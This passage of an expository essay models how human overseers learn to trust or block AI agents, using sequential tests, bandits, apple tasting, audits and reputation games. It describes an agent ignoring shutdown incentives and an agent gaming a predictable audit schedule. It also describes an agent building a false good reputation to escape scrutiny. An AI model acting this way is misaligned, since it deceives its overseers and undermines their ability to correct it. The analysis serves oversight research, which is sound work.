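In the slow-evidence example, the threshold is 3/7. If the overseer starts with a belief of 0.05, then L = 2.66, M = ln 2 = 0.69 and η = 0.044, so she lets through an average of between 60 and 75 harmful rounds. At a loss of 40 per round, the expected total loss is 2,400 to 3,000. The table shows how this changes with her prior and the kind of evidence.

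| Prior | Incident rate, harmful vs safe | Average harmful rounds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20% vs 10% | 13 to 28 | 500 to 1,130 |
| 0.05 | 20% vs 10% | 60 to 75 | 2,400 to 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 20% vs 10% | 149 to 165 | 6,000 to 6,600 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% vs 0.1% | 6,900 to 8,700 | 275,000 to 346,000 |

Misplaced confidence adds fairly little harm. Halving the prior odds of harm adds only about 16 rounds, so an overseer who starts at 0.001 waits less than three times as long as one who starts at 0.05. Rare, large incidents add much more harm. The last row uses the earlier variant in which each incident causes a loss of 69,900, which keeps the average loss per harmful round at 40. The overseer sees 14 to 17 incidents on average before she changes her mind, compared with 12 to 15 in the original version, but each causes over a hundred times as much loss.

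Individual runs vary a lot around these averages. In the second row, the standard deviation of τ is roughly 60 rounds, about as large as the average. The fastest possible crossing requires an incident in each of the first four rounds, which happens once in 625 runs.

Tong's upper bound can be loose when a very informative outcome is also rare. Suppose an error message appears in one in a thousand harmful rounds and one in a million safe rounds. M rises to 6.9, and the upper bound rises from 75 rounds to 190, although the extra evidence can only help her. *On Excess Over the Boundary* (Lorden, 1970) proves a bound on the average overshoot that handles such cases better. It replaces M with the average squared upward step divided by η, which lowers the upper bound to 109 rounds. Without the error message, Tong's bound is tighter.

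Better statistics would not let the overseer react much sooner unless she accepted more false alarms. Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total crosses an upper or a lower boundary. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The overseer's rule is the same test without the lower boundary. Starting from 0.05, she would suspect a safe agent at some point in at most 7% of cases.

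### One round in the warehouse

The bounds do not apply to the warehouse example, because a single accident rules out the safe type and makes M infinite. But even the mildest result of a harmful grab doubles the odds of harm, which takes the operator past her threshold. She therefore allows exactly one harmful grab, with an average loss of 840.

The amount of harm depends only slightly on her starting so close to the threshold. From a prior of 0.05, she would need four mild outcomes in a row to cross it, but a single accident would still be enough, and nine in ten harmful grabs lead to one. There would be 1.11 harmful rounds on average.

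### Willing to stop, but not asked

Past the threshold, the overseer picks *oversee*, but she still cannot override a *play*, so she can stop the action only if the agent asks. She no longer has to treat the ask as a warning, because she has already learned from past outcomes to stop the action.

An agent that shares her goals will usually provide that chance. Tong shows that once her belief has passed q*, the agent asks about a harmful action whenever b, the probability it assigns to her minding the harm, is above b*. She then switches the action off and sees no new outcome that could change her mind, so in this model the harm stops for good. Asking still adds a loss every round. In the warehouse, the loss falls from 840 per round to 100.

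If b is at or below b*, the harm continues. Suppose the robot thinks there is only a 10% chance that the operator minds (b = 0.10). Asking would avoid an average loss of 84 but incur a loss of 100, so the robot plays. Even if the operator is certain of the danger and picks *oversee* every morning, the robot does not see her choice when it plays. It therefore learns nothing about her, b stays at 0.10, and the stack keeps falling.

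The agent's short-sightedness causes this trap. If it asked once and she stopped the grab, it would know that she minds and save 740 in every later round. Suppose each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Asking once is then worth 0.10 × (840 + 9 × 740) − 100 = 650. An agent that looked ahead would ask even if it put the chance that she minds at only 2%.

The agent may also fail to ask because its reward differs from the human's. A robot with a private reward of more than 740 for each completed grab does better by toppling the stack than by asking and being stopped. Overman and Bayati bound the harm when each player's reward consists of a shared part and a private part of at most κ per round. They prove that if an agent gains by switching from *ask* to *play* in some situation, the switch harms the human by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of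 each round relative to the one before. With κ = 10 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 400, or about half the harm of one harmful grab. With κ = 100, it is 4,000. Neither player in their game has private information, so the bound does not directly apply to Tong's game.

A well-meant design can fail in the same way because of a programming error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which a machine is supposed to learn what people value, but mistakes in its reward function remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. In the warehouse, the designers might mistakenly program the robot to be certain that operators don't mind a fallen stack. Then b is 0, and neither the overseer's experience nor the robot's foresight will make it ask. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module is correct.

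The overseer's growing knowledge could also affect how often a cooperative agent defers to her. Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, at least one of the best joint plans has the AI always wait for her. Seeing outcomes brings the overseer closer to knowing what the AI knows, at least about its type. But in some of Garber and colleagues' games, giving the human more information makes the AI wait less often under the best plan. This can't happen in Tong's model, because a higher q can only make asking more worthwhile, but that model is very simple, with two types on each side.

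In simulation, an agent and its overseer can learn their roles together. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a grid, then added lava on its usual route and left its original policy unchanged. A second layer learned when to ask, while a simulated human learned when to oversee, and both lost 50 points for each unsafe move. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, by which time the pair stepped in on about 28% of moves. This is encouraging evidence that the harm can stop, but the pair learned from the agent's moves into lava.

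### What a believed ask would save

So far, the overseer has learned only from outcomes. Tong also considers an overseer who chooses between *trust* and *oversee* using the belief she held when the round began, and takes the agent's ask into account only afterwards. Suppose the agent's fixed policy is to ask in every round if it is harmful and never to ask if it is safe. Its first ask does not prevent that round's harm, but it raises her belief that the agent is harmful to 1 for the next round.

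Tong's Proposition 4 compares this policy with playing forever while she never intervenes. In the warehouse, asking costs 100 in every round, worth 100/(1 − γ) in total. With probability b, the operator minds the harm, and asking saves 840 in every round from the second onwards, worth 840γ/(1 − γ). The average gain is therefore

(840bγ − 100)/(1 − γ).

This gain is positive when b is above b** = b*/γ. The threshold is higher than b* because the agent takes the loss from its first ask a round before it gets any benefit. With γ = 0.9, b** is 0.13, and at b = 0.5 the gain is 2,780.

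Tong does not claim this policy is the best available. An obvious flaw is that it keeps asking an operator even after she has shown that she doesn't mind, by trusting when she knew the danger. An agent that stopped asking once she had shown this would gain about 3,190 instead of 2,780, and would do better than playing forever whenever b was above about 0.03.

Perpetual play is also a weak alternative, since outcomes would eventually change the overseer's mind anyway. Tong leaves the comparison with passive learning open, because in general it depends on the whole distribution of τ. It becomes simple if the overseer minds the harm and there is no discounting. Let D be the average loss from a harmful round and c the cost of an ask. If the agent waits for outcomes to convince her, the pair loses D in each of τ rounds and c in every round after that. With the lagged ask, it loses D + c in the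 first round and c in every later one. On average, the lagged ask therefore gains

(D − c) × E[τ] − D.

This is positive if passive learning takes more than D/(D − c) rounds on average. The threshold is 1.135 rounds in the warehouse. In the slow-evidence example, it is 1.143 rounds if the cost of an ask, c, is 5, which was chosen to keep c/D close to its value in the warehouse.

| | Warehouse, prior 0.30 | Slow evidence, prior 0.05 |
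|---|---|---|
| Harmful rounds, outcomes only | 1 | 60 to 75 |
| Harmful rounds, ask believed one round late | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful rounds, ask believed at once | 0 | 0 |
| Gain over outcomes only, lagged ask | −100 | 2,050 to 2,600 |
| Gain over outcomes only, immediate ask | 740 | 2,090 to 2,640 |

In the warehouse, the lagged ask wastes 100 and gains nothing, because the stack falls in the first round either way and the operator then needs no further evidence. Even from a prior of 0.05, passive learning takes only 1.11 rounds on average, which is still slightly too fast for the lagged ask to be worthwhile. When evidence comes slowly, the same ask reduces the number of harmful rounds from between 60 and 75 to one, and the lag hardly matters.

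Discounting reduces the benefit, because much of the avoided harm lies far in the future. In the slow-evidence example with γ = 0.99, there is a number θ, about 0.185, for which the average of 0.99 × exp(θX) is exactly 1, where X is one step in her log-odds. By another of Wald's results, the average of 0.99^τ × exp(θ × (L + overshoot)) is then also 1. Since the overshoot is between 0 and M, the average of 0.99^τ is between 0.54 and 0.61. The lagged ask is therefore worth about 1,300 to 1,600 more than waiting.

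All these gains require an overseer who eventually believes the ask. If she never does, she has only the outcomes to go on.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Average loss per round is a reasonable measure only if the overseer can absorb the losses and carry on. One harmful round is always enough to convince the operator, but that does little to make up for the injury if the stack falls on someone.

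Slow evidence makes this worse. Suppose that each harmful round in the slow-evidence example also carries a 1% chance of permanent damage that nobody notices at the time, such as a leak of customer data. The probability of avoiding such damage throughout the learning period is the average of 0.99^τ, which is between 0.54 and 0.61. An overseer who starts at 0.05 therefore has a 39% to 46% chance of suffering such damage at least once before she is willing to intervene.

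*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies learning when some mistakes are irreparable. In its model, an agent faces a new situation each round and can either act or ask a mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. That chance has to approach the mentor's, whereas ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per round shrink to zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become rare.

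Their negative result is that, in general, an agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help the agent in the others. For example, take a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent must guess in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. In their construction, a wrong action carries an average risk of only about 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 80,000.

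The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour is structured enough. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and that the mentor's policy comes from a class that could be learned if mistakes were harmless. Their algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, checks them against the mentor at random times, and asks for help whenever a situation is too unlike those in which the mentor has already recommended the proposed action. As the number of rounds grows, the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

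However, the questions may take a long time to become rare. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound over a million rounds is 10% of rounds when n = 1 and about 72% when n = 10.

The agent in this model only has to avoid catastrophe, which in many settings it could do by never attempting anything useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some moves are permanent. In their example, an agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without other information, it cannot find out which is which without risking low rewards forever. They prove that if the agent has a mentor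 and the same kind of similarity assumption holds, its average shortfall from the mentor's rewards and the share of rounds in which it asks a question both go to zero.

The roles are reversed in Tong's game, where the agent knows about the danger and the overseer does not, so these theorems do not apply directly to the overseer. She has a similar difficulty, though, because she needs the information before the action runs. The agent's ask can give her that information only if she believes it in the same round.

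Near misses could also warn her in time, but only one in ten harmful grabs in the warehouse ends in a near miss. In the other nine, her first evidence of the broken bracket is a dropped item or a fallen stack.

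## What happens when blocking an action also ends the evidence?

Tong's overseer can stop an action only if the agent asks her about it. Many real supervisors can step in without being asked. A floor manager can take a robot off a task, and an engineer can refuse to merge an agent's code. So suppose the overseer can block any proposal, whether or not the agent asks, and that blocking is worth 0.

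Once the overseer's belief q passes the threshold q*, she blocks the action. This stops the harm even if the robot never asks her and thinks she wouldn't mind. But a blocked action has no outcome, so she learns nothing from that round and starts the next with the same belief. Because a myopic overseer decides from her belief alone, she blocks the action in every later round too. She would want this if the robot is harmful, but if it is safe, she permanently loses a useful robot without ever learning that it was safe.

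This can happen within two rounds. In the slow-evidence example, an overseer who starts at 0.30 has a threshold of about 0.43. An incident in the first round takes her to 0.46. If the first round is quiet and the second has an incident, she reaches 0.432, which is just enough. A safe agent has incidents in 10% of rounds, so by the end of round 2 she has permanently blocked 19% of safe agents.

### How often she blocks a safe agent for good

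The long-run figure comes from the likelihood ratio, the product of h(o)/s(o) over all outcomes so far. The ratio starts at 1, and the overseer blocks once it exceeds the threshold odds divided by her prior odds. If her prior probability is 0.05, her prior odds are 1/19, so with threshold odds of 0.75 she blocks once the ratio exceeds 14.25.

If the agent is safe, this ratio is a martingale, which means it stays the same on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. An incident doubles it and a quiet round multiplies it by 8/9, so the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. Otherwise a gambler could beat a fair game by quitting at c. For this overseer the limit is 1/14.25, or 7.0%. This is the false-alarm rate given earlier, but each false alarm is now a permanent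 block.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the probability that the overseer blocks. Suppose the gambler stops betting when she blocks. If she never blocks, the ratio shrinks to 0, because the evidence eventually favours the safe type. If she does block, the ratio is at most 28.5, because the last incident at most doubled it. The gambler's average final money must still be 1, so the probability of blocking is at least 1/28.5, or 3.5%.

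| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to block | Share of safe agents blocked forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.75 | 29% to 57% |
| 0.05 | 14.25 | 3.5% to 7.0% |
| 0.001 | 749 | 0.07% to 0.13% |

These ranges stay the same if incidents are a hundred times rarer under both types, because each incident still doubles the odds. The overseer takes longer to make the mistake but makes it about as often.

When the overseer blocks, she puts the probability that the agent is unsafe between 0.43 and 0.60. If her prior matches the real mix of agents, 40% to 57% of the agents she blocks are therefore safe, even though she has calculated correctly. A myopic overseer blocks as soon as the evidence slightly favors it, and in this version of the game the decision is permanent because she learns nothing more about the agent after blocking.

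In the warehouse, exactly 5% of safe grabs end in later instability, and one such result is enough to make the operator block the robot for good. Any other result of a safe grab clears the robot at once.

With slow evidence and a prior of 0.05, the overseer therefore loses a total of 2,400 to 3,000 on average when she trusts a harmful agent, and then the losses stop. When she blocks a safe agent, she loses 30 in every later round. Averaged over all agents, the power to block eventually reduces her losses by 0.05 × 40 = 2 per round. Wrongly blocking safe agents cancels between 1 and 2 of that, at least half the benefit, but she is still no worse off than she would be without the power.

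### Why Tong's overseer escapes the trap

In Tong's game, an overseer who wrongly suspects a safe agent keeps getting evidence from outcomes, because a safe agent never gains by asking and so keeps playing. In the slow-evidence example, her log-odds fall by 0.037 per round on average until she trusts the agent again.

Her suspicion does no harm in the meantime, because the agent never asks. She could recover faster by paying attention to the agent's move. If only a safe agent would play when she is this suspicious, a single play shows her that the agent is safe.

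Tong remarks that the model has no "cost of shutdown", since switching an action off lasts for only one round. That is right when the agent can play again in the next round. When the overseer can block on her own, each shutdown also lasts one round, but it doesn't change the belief that led her to block, so she blocks again.

Whichever rule applies, an overseer who trusts the agent sees the outcomes of its actions and can use them to correct misplaced trust. Blocking prevents those outcomes, so she can't correct a mistaken block unless evidence reaches her some other way. The weakness that lets an uncooperative agent go on doing harm under Tong's overseer also keeps her from giving up on a good one.

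### Greedy choice

This is an old problem in the theory of *multi-armed bandits*, the study of repeated choices among options, called "arms", with unknown payoffs. The overseer's two arms are allowing the action, which has an uncertain payoff, and blocking it, for which the payoff is always 0. A myopic overseer is *greedy*, meaning it always chooses the arm that currently looks best.

Economists call a permanent failure to find the best option *incomplete learning*. In a classic 1974 analysis, Michael Rothschild considered a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price. The shop may settle on the wrong price forever, because it can't tell from its sales at one price how much it would have sold at another.

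Researchers had long known that greedy choice fails in simple examples, but not how general the failure was. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of customers who each buy one of two products, choosing the one with the better record after seeing every earlier review. If each product starts with N reviews and the two are close in quality, the chance that nobody ever buys the better one again is at least on the order of 1/√N. Quadrupling the number of initial reviews therefore only halves this lower bound. Pessimistic customers, who mark a product down when they have little information about it, do no better. This is discouraging for an overseer who hopes to avoid mistakes by demanding more proof before she trusts.

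They also prove a simple result for Bayesian choosers whose priors are correct. Suppose an overseer assigns each job to one of two coding agents, and expects agent A to succeed 70% of the time and agent B 60%. The probability that she never gives B a job is at least 0.70 − 0.60 = 10%. The proof uses the fact that A's expected lead over B is a martingale, so its average stays at its starting value of 0.10. The lead must have fallen to 0 or below by the time she first chooses B, and it can never exceed 1, so its average can stay at 0.10 only if there is at least a 10% chance that she never chooses B. If her beliefs about the two agents are independent, B's real ability doesn't affect this chance, because only A's record determines whether she ever tries B.

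*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that, for finite sets of hypotheses, greedy choice works exactly when the true hypothesis has no *decoy*. A decoy is a false hypothesis that ranks an inferior option best but predicts that option's payoff correctly, so choosing that option never exposes the error.

In the slow-evidence example, "harmful" is a decoy for "safe" because the best choice under "harmful" is to block, and blocking yields the predicted 0 even if the action is safe. But "safe" is not a decoy for "harmful", because the best choice under "safe" is to allow the action, which yields an average of −40 instead of the predicted +30 if the action is harmful. Slivkins and colleagues prove that without a decoy, a greedy algorithm's total shortfall from the best option grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. With a decoy, some starting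 data give it a positive probability of choosing the wrong option forever. Their algorithm acts on the single best-fitting hypothesis, whereas the overseer averages over both, but the likelihood-ratio calculation gives the same asymmetry for her.

They also point out that greedy choice deserves little credit when it succeeds. Without a decoy, almost any algorithm would succeed, as long as it doesn't keep choosing an option already known to be inferior.

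Variety among jobs can remove a decoy. Suppose one job in ten is urgent, and an urgent job without an incident is worth 200 instead of 100. Allowing an urgent job is worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 600 = +120 if the agent is safe, and 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 600 = +40 if it is harmful. The overseer therefore allows urgent jobs whatever she believes, so she keeps seeing outcomes and eventually learns the agent's type. This works only if the agent's type is the same on urgent jobs as on ordinary ones. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy choice can succeed when situations are varied enough and payoffs depend on them in a simple, known way, but often fails when the relationship is more flexible.

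### Apple tasting

An overseer often has to judge many proposals, allowing some and blocking others. Computer scientists call this problem *apple tasting*. A learner either tastes each apple or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) note in *Apple Tasting* that a spam filter faces the same difficulty, because users rarely check the messages it has hidden. A court that predicts reoffending does too, because it cannot see what a person it kept in prison would have done outside.

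Helmbold and colleagues, who introduced the problem in 2000, showed how to convert an ordinary learning algorithm, which sees every answer, into one that sees only the answers for accepted items. If the ordinary algorithm wrongly accepts at most M₊ items and wrongly rejects at most M₋, the converted one makes on average at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes over T rounds. With at most five mistakes of each kind and 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 10 mistakes to about 452. All of the increase comes from wrong rejections. The learner has to spend some tastings on apples it expects to be bad, because it would otherwise never discover that it was wrong about them.

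Raman and colleagues show that when one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right, the number of mistakes it cannot avoid stays bounded, grows in proportion to √T, or grows in proportion to T. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of apple and exactly one is bad. The learner can taste everything until it meets the bad kind, making only one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, the number of mistakes grows like √T. With full feedback, the learner would need only one mistake in either case.

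When the list of hypotheses is finite, the number of mistakes stays bounded as long as the learner is willing to taste apples it doubts. This suggests that an overseer with only two hypotheses gets stuck because of how she chooses, not because the problem is especially hard. The comparison is imperfect, since tasting an apple shows whether it is good or bad, while a harmful agent does no harm in most rounds. Raman and colleagues prove that when no hypothesis is exactly right, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis must grow at least like √T for any nontrivial learning problem.

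A learner that can choose the order of the apples may do much better. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, give the example of a company that is deciding which job applicants to interview and can choose the order. When one hypothesis is exactly right, they find four possible patterns as the number of cases increases: the number of mistakes stays bounded, grows at most logarithmically, grows roughly as the square root, or grows linearly.

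Suppose a robot can lift safely up to some unknown weight, and every heavier lift ends in an accident. If an adversary picks the loads, it can make the overseer wrong in a constant share of rounds. If she has the whole list and can choose the order, she can start with the lightest load and work upwards. She stops after the first accident, which is her only mistake. Choosing the order doesn't help much in the example with one good kind of apple, because she still doesn't know which kind to try first. It helps with the robot because she knows that a successful lift at one weight guarantees safety at every lower weight.

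### Would a more patient overseer do better?

A patient overseer counts later rounds as well as the present one, so she is willing to give up some immediate benefit to get information. Whether this makes her more or less tolerant of risk depends on how she gets that information.

Suppose that a single trial reveals the agent's type, the type never changes, she can block at no cost, and no harm is permanent. Let f_L be the value of a safe action and |f_H| the loss from a harmful one, and let γ again be the discount factor. If she allows the action once, she gains f_L in every round if the agent is safe, which is worth f_L/(1 − γ) in total. If it is harmful, she loses |f_H| once and then blocks. The trial is worthwhile when

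(1 − q) × f_L/(1 − γ) > q × |f_H|,

which means that q is below f_L/(f_L + (1 − γ)|f_H|).

With the warehouse payoffs and γ = 0.9, this threshold is 430/(430 + 84), or about 0.84, compared with 0.34 for a myopic overseer. At q = 0.80, the next grab has an expected value of 0.20 × 430 − 0.80 × 840 = −586. A patient operator still allows it, because the 20% chance that the robot is safe adds an expected 0.20 × 430 × 9 = 774 from later rounds. She is therefore less likely to block a safe robot permanently, but she allows more harm at first.

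The effect reverses if the overseer gets her information from inspection. Suppose she can't see the damage from a harmful action, so she learns nothing by allowing it, but she can inspect the agent before the action runs and learn its type with certainty. Inspecting lowers her payoff by 100, and blocking a harmful agent doesn't lower it at all. The agent's type is again permanent. If she is myopic and would otherwise trust the agent, she inspects when the expected loss she avoids this round, 840q, exceeds 100, which means q is above about 0.12. If she is patient, she counts the loss that one inspection prevents in every round, which is worth 840q/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, she inspects whenever q is above about 0.012.

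Inspection also protects safe agents. When q is above 0.34, the myopic overseer would block if she couldn't inspect. She inspects first as long as the chance of saving a good action from being blocked is worth at least 100, which is true up to q = 0.77. The patient overseer's limit is 0.98, so she would inspect almost any agent once before either trusting it or giving up on it.

A patient overseer can still freeze when evidence is slow. In the slow-evidence example with γ = 0.99, even a trial that revealed the type at once would not be worthwhile above q = 30/(30 + 0.4), or about 0.987. Real trials are less informative, so her threshold is no higher than this. Starting from q = 0.05, she would give up at a likelihood ratio of at most 1,425, and by the same fair-game argument she permanently blocks at least 0.035% of safe agents. This is perhaps a hundredth of the myopic overseer's rate, but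 it stays above zero for any γ below 1, because at some point she expects the next trial to lose more than it gains, and once she stops, her belief doesn't change.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves a much stronger result for a decision-maker who repeatedly picks a number x, such as a price or an advertising level, and observes y = α + βx plus random noise. She doesn't know the intercept α or the slope β, and she updates her beliefs correctly. To learn the slope, she has to keep varying x. Each round adds to the precision of her slope estimate roughly in proportion to the squared difference between the new x and the average of the earlier ones, so repeating her usual choice adds almost nothing.

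One of their examples is a firm whose payoff is y − x²/2, where y is sales, so the best x equals the slope. If the true intercept and slope are both 10 (α = β = 10), a firm that believes the slope is 8 and the intercept is 26 will choose x = 8 and expect sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Actual sales also average 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, so the results give the firm no reason to revise its beliefs. It earns an average of 58 per round, but would earn 60 if it chose x = 10.

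Kaji and colleagues' companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), shows that a decision-maker typically never learns the true slope if her choices respond smoothly to her beliefs, as a myopic one's often do. Part II extends this to a patient decision-maker who experiments optimally. When she is nearly certain, a small experiment sacrifices very little, but the information it yields is worth very little too, and for any discount factor below 1 her experiments fade out too soon to reveal the true slope. Under the conditions Kaji and colleagues set, she knows from the start that her best strategy will never reveal the truth. They conclude that "myopia is not the root cause".

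An overseer who adjusts a robot's speed limit could get stuck in the same way, learning the accident rate at one speed but not how it changes with speed. The loss may be small, as it is for the firm. But blocking is all-or-nothing, so a wrong block loses all the value the agent would have provided.

An overseer who looks ahead only to the end of her shift would be in the position of the newcomers in Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. Each newcomer controls a short run of rounds, sees the full record, and plans optimally for that run but cares nothing about what follows. The small experiments of many such shifts may not add up to enough evidence. The paper proves that, for two options with uncertain success rates and a small penalty for using either, any fixed shift length leaves a positive probability that everyone gives up on the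 better option after a limited number of tries. The proven lower bound on this probability shrinks exponentially as shifts get longer. How fast the true probability falls is an open question, so long shifts may help a good deal in practice.

### Trials and audits

A wrong block can be corrected by occasionally letting the agent act anyway, as a trial. A myopic overseer will never choose to do this, because she expects every trial to lose money. In the slow-evidence example, she expects to lose up to 12 on the first trial after a block. Someone else, such as her employer or a regulator, therefore has to require the trials. Banihashem and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their short-lived planners, and Kaji and colleagues note that compulsory experiments or outside data could overturn their negative result.

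Suppose a rule makes the overseer allow the action in a random one in twenty of the rounds she would otherwise block. If the agent is safe, her belief that it is harmful falls back to her threshold after at most about 22 trials on average, or around 440 rounds. She might block the action again later, but because the trials never stop, her belief eventually settles near 0 and she trusts the agent permanently. If the agent is harmful, the trials cause an average loss of 40/20 = 2 per round forever. With a 5% prior that the agent is harmful, this averages 0.1 per round across all agents, while the loss from wrong blocks would have been between 1 and 2. The trials are therefore worthwhile here, though the delay matters if she needs the agent soon.

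She could also make the trials rarer over time. If she allows the action with probability 1/√n in the nth round after a block, she runs about 22 trials in the first 140 rounds and 200 in the first 10,000. If the agent is harmful, her total loss over T rounds grows like √T, as in apple tasting, so her average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A probability of 1/n would reduce the loss further but produce trials much too slowly, with only about 21 in the first billion rounds.

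Trials can also come from people who are more trusting than their peers. In the customer model of Banihashem and colleagues, a small share of optimists, who give a little-tried product the benefit of the doubt, can produce enough evidence for everyone else. The loss incurred while learning is roughly inversely proportional to their share. If the optimists are only mildly optimistic, a fixed chance of permanent failure remains.

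Running trials to gather evidence is unacceptable if a trial can do irreversible damage. If each trial of a harmful agent has a 1% chance of causing permanent damage, 200 trials have an 87% chance of causing it at least once. Inspecting the proposed action without running it is safer, where possible.

Inspection also corrects misplaced trust when harm is invisible. One inspection is enough if the agent's type never changes and inspections are always accurate. Random audits become useful when the type can change. Suppose a sound robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming harmful in each round. Suppose also that an audit costs 100 and takes place before the action, and that someone repairs the robot at no cost once an audit finds the fault. If the overseer audits a share p of rounds, she pays 100p per round, and each fault does about 840/p of damage before she finds it. The total is lowest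 when p is the square root of 8.4/10,000, or about 0.029, which means auditing about one grab in 35. Audits and undetected harm together would then cost about 5.7 per round, compared with 100 if she audited every grab.

The audits should be hard to predict. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) compares learners that can randomise with learners that follow a fixed rule, when an adversary chooses the cases. If the best hypothesis is wrong k times in T rounds, the number of mistakes on the harder problems grows roughly like k + √T with randomisation and √(kT) without it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million rounds with k = 1,000 give about 2,000 mistakes with randomisation and 32,000 without it. The learner gets no feedback on items it rejects, so an adversary that can predict when a fixed rule will reject can put the cases that matter in those rounds. A warehouse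 robot may not be adversarial, but a fixed audit schedule could still miss a fault that appears only on the night shift, and an agent that learned the schedule could behave well only when a check was due.

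## Can a strategic agent keep its type hidden?

So far, the agent's behavior has not depended on what the overseer believes. In Tong's proof that the overseer's belief converges, the harmful agent repeats one action forever. It also shares the overseer's payoff, so it gains nothing by misleading her. A *strategic agent* has its own interests and considers what overseers will conclude from its actions. It could behave well for months to get them to stop watching.

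Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually with a firm or a central bank in the agent's place. One of their main results is that a patient agent can profit from a good reputation. Another is that overseers almost surely learn the agent's type. These results are compatible because the first concerns the agent's payoff and the second concerns the overseers' beliefs. The harm the agent does requires a separate analysis.

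### One agent, many overseers

The agent plays every round, with a new overseer each time. Each overseer can read the whole public record, but she is myopic because she has no stake in later rounds. In each round, the agent chooses safe or harmful conduct, and the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it closely. The payoffs below, with the agent's first, come from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003). The paper's rows and columns are abstract, and the labels are added here to apply the game to oversight.

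| | Trust | Oversee |
|---|---|---|
| Safe conduct | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Harmful conduct | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent earns 1 more from harmful conduct than from safe conduct, whether the overseer trusts it or oversees it, and it earns 2 more when she trusts it than when she oversees it. If she thinks the agent will be safe with probability x, she expects 3x from trusting and 1 + x from overseeing, so she trusts when x is above one half. In a single round, the agent would therefore choose harm, she would oversee, and each would earn 1. Oversight here limits the damage but does not prevent it, so there is still an outcome to record, whereas blocking the action would leave none.

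The overseers now have a small doubt about whether the agent is strategic. With probability r it is a *commitment type*, which here means it is always safe whatever the incentives, and otherwise it is strategic. The overseers' current value of r is the agent's *reputation*. A high r reassures them, unlike a high q in Tong's game, which alarmed the overseer.

### A limited supply of surprises

Suppose first that the record shows exactly what the agent did. If an overseer expects safe conduct with probability x and then observes it, the agent's reputation rises from r to r/x, because a commitment type was certain to act safely. An overseer withholds trust only if x is at most one half, so the agent's reputation at least doubles each time she withholds trust and the agent acts safely anyway. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) makes this point for the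 same game.

A probability that starts at 0.01 can double at most six times, to 0.64, because a seventh doubling would take it above 1. One that starts at one in a million can double 19 times. In the first case, the overseer therefore distrusts an always-safe agent in at most six rounds, though not necessarily the first six.

This limits how badly the agent can do. If it always acts safely, it earns 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in all the others. In the worst case, those six rounds come first, which gives a discounted average of 2γ⁶ per round, where γ is the discount factor. That is 1.06 for γ = 0.9 and 1.88 for γ = 0.99. A strategic agent can always imitate the commitment type, so it must earn at least this much in any Nash equilibrium.

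Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a general result about the agent's *Stackelberg action*, the fixed action to which it would most like to commit publicly. If overseers give any positive probability to a type that always takes this action, then as the agent becomes more patient, its guaranteed payoff approaches what it would earn by committing. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, this holds even if overseers also consider many other commitment types. The results of earlier models depended heavily on which unusual type the modeller included.

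Those earlier models, which Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson published in 1982, had a fixed last round. In the best-known model, a chain of shops faces one possible competitor after another and can fight each newcomer at a loss or make room for it. If there is even a small chance that the chain always fights, competitors stay away until the last few rounds, and the number of those rounds doesn't depend on how long the game is. Similarly, an overseer may find that an agent with a known retirement date behaves well for most of its service and badly at the end.

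### Surprises in noisy records

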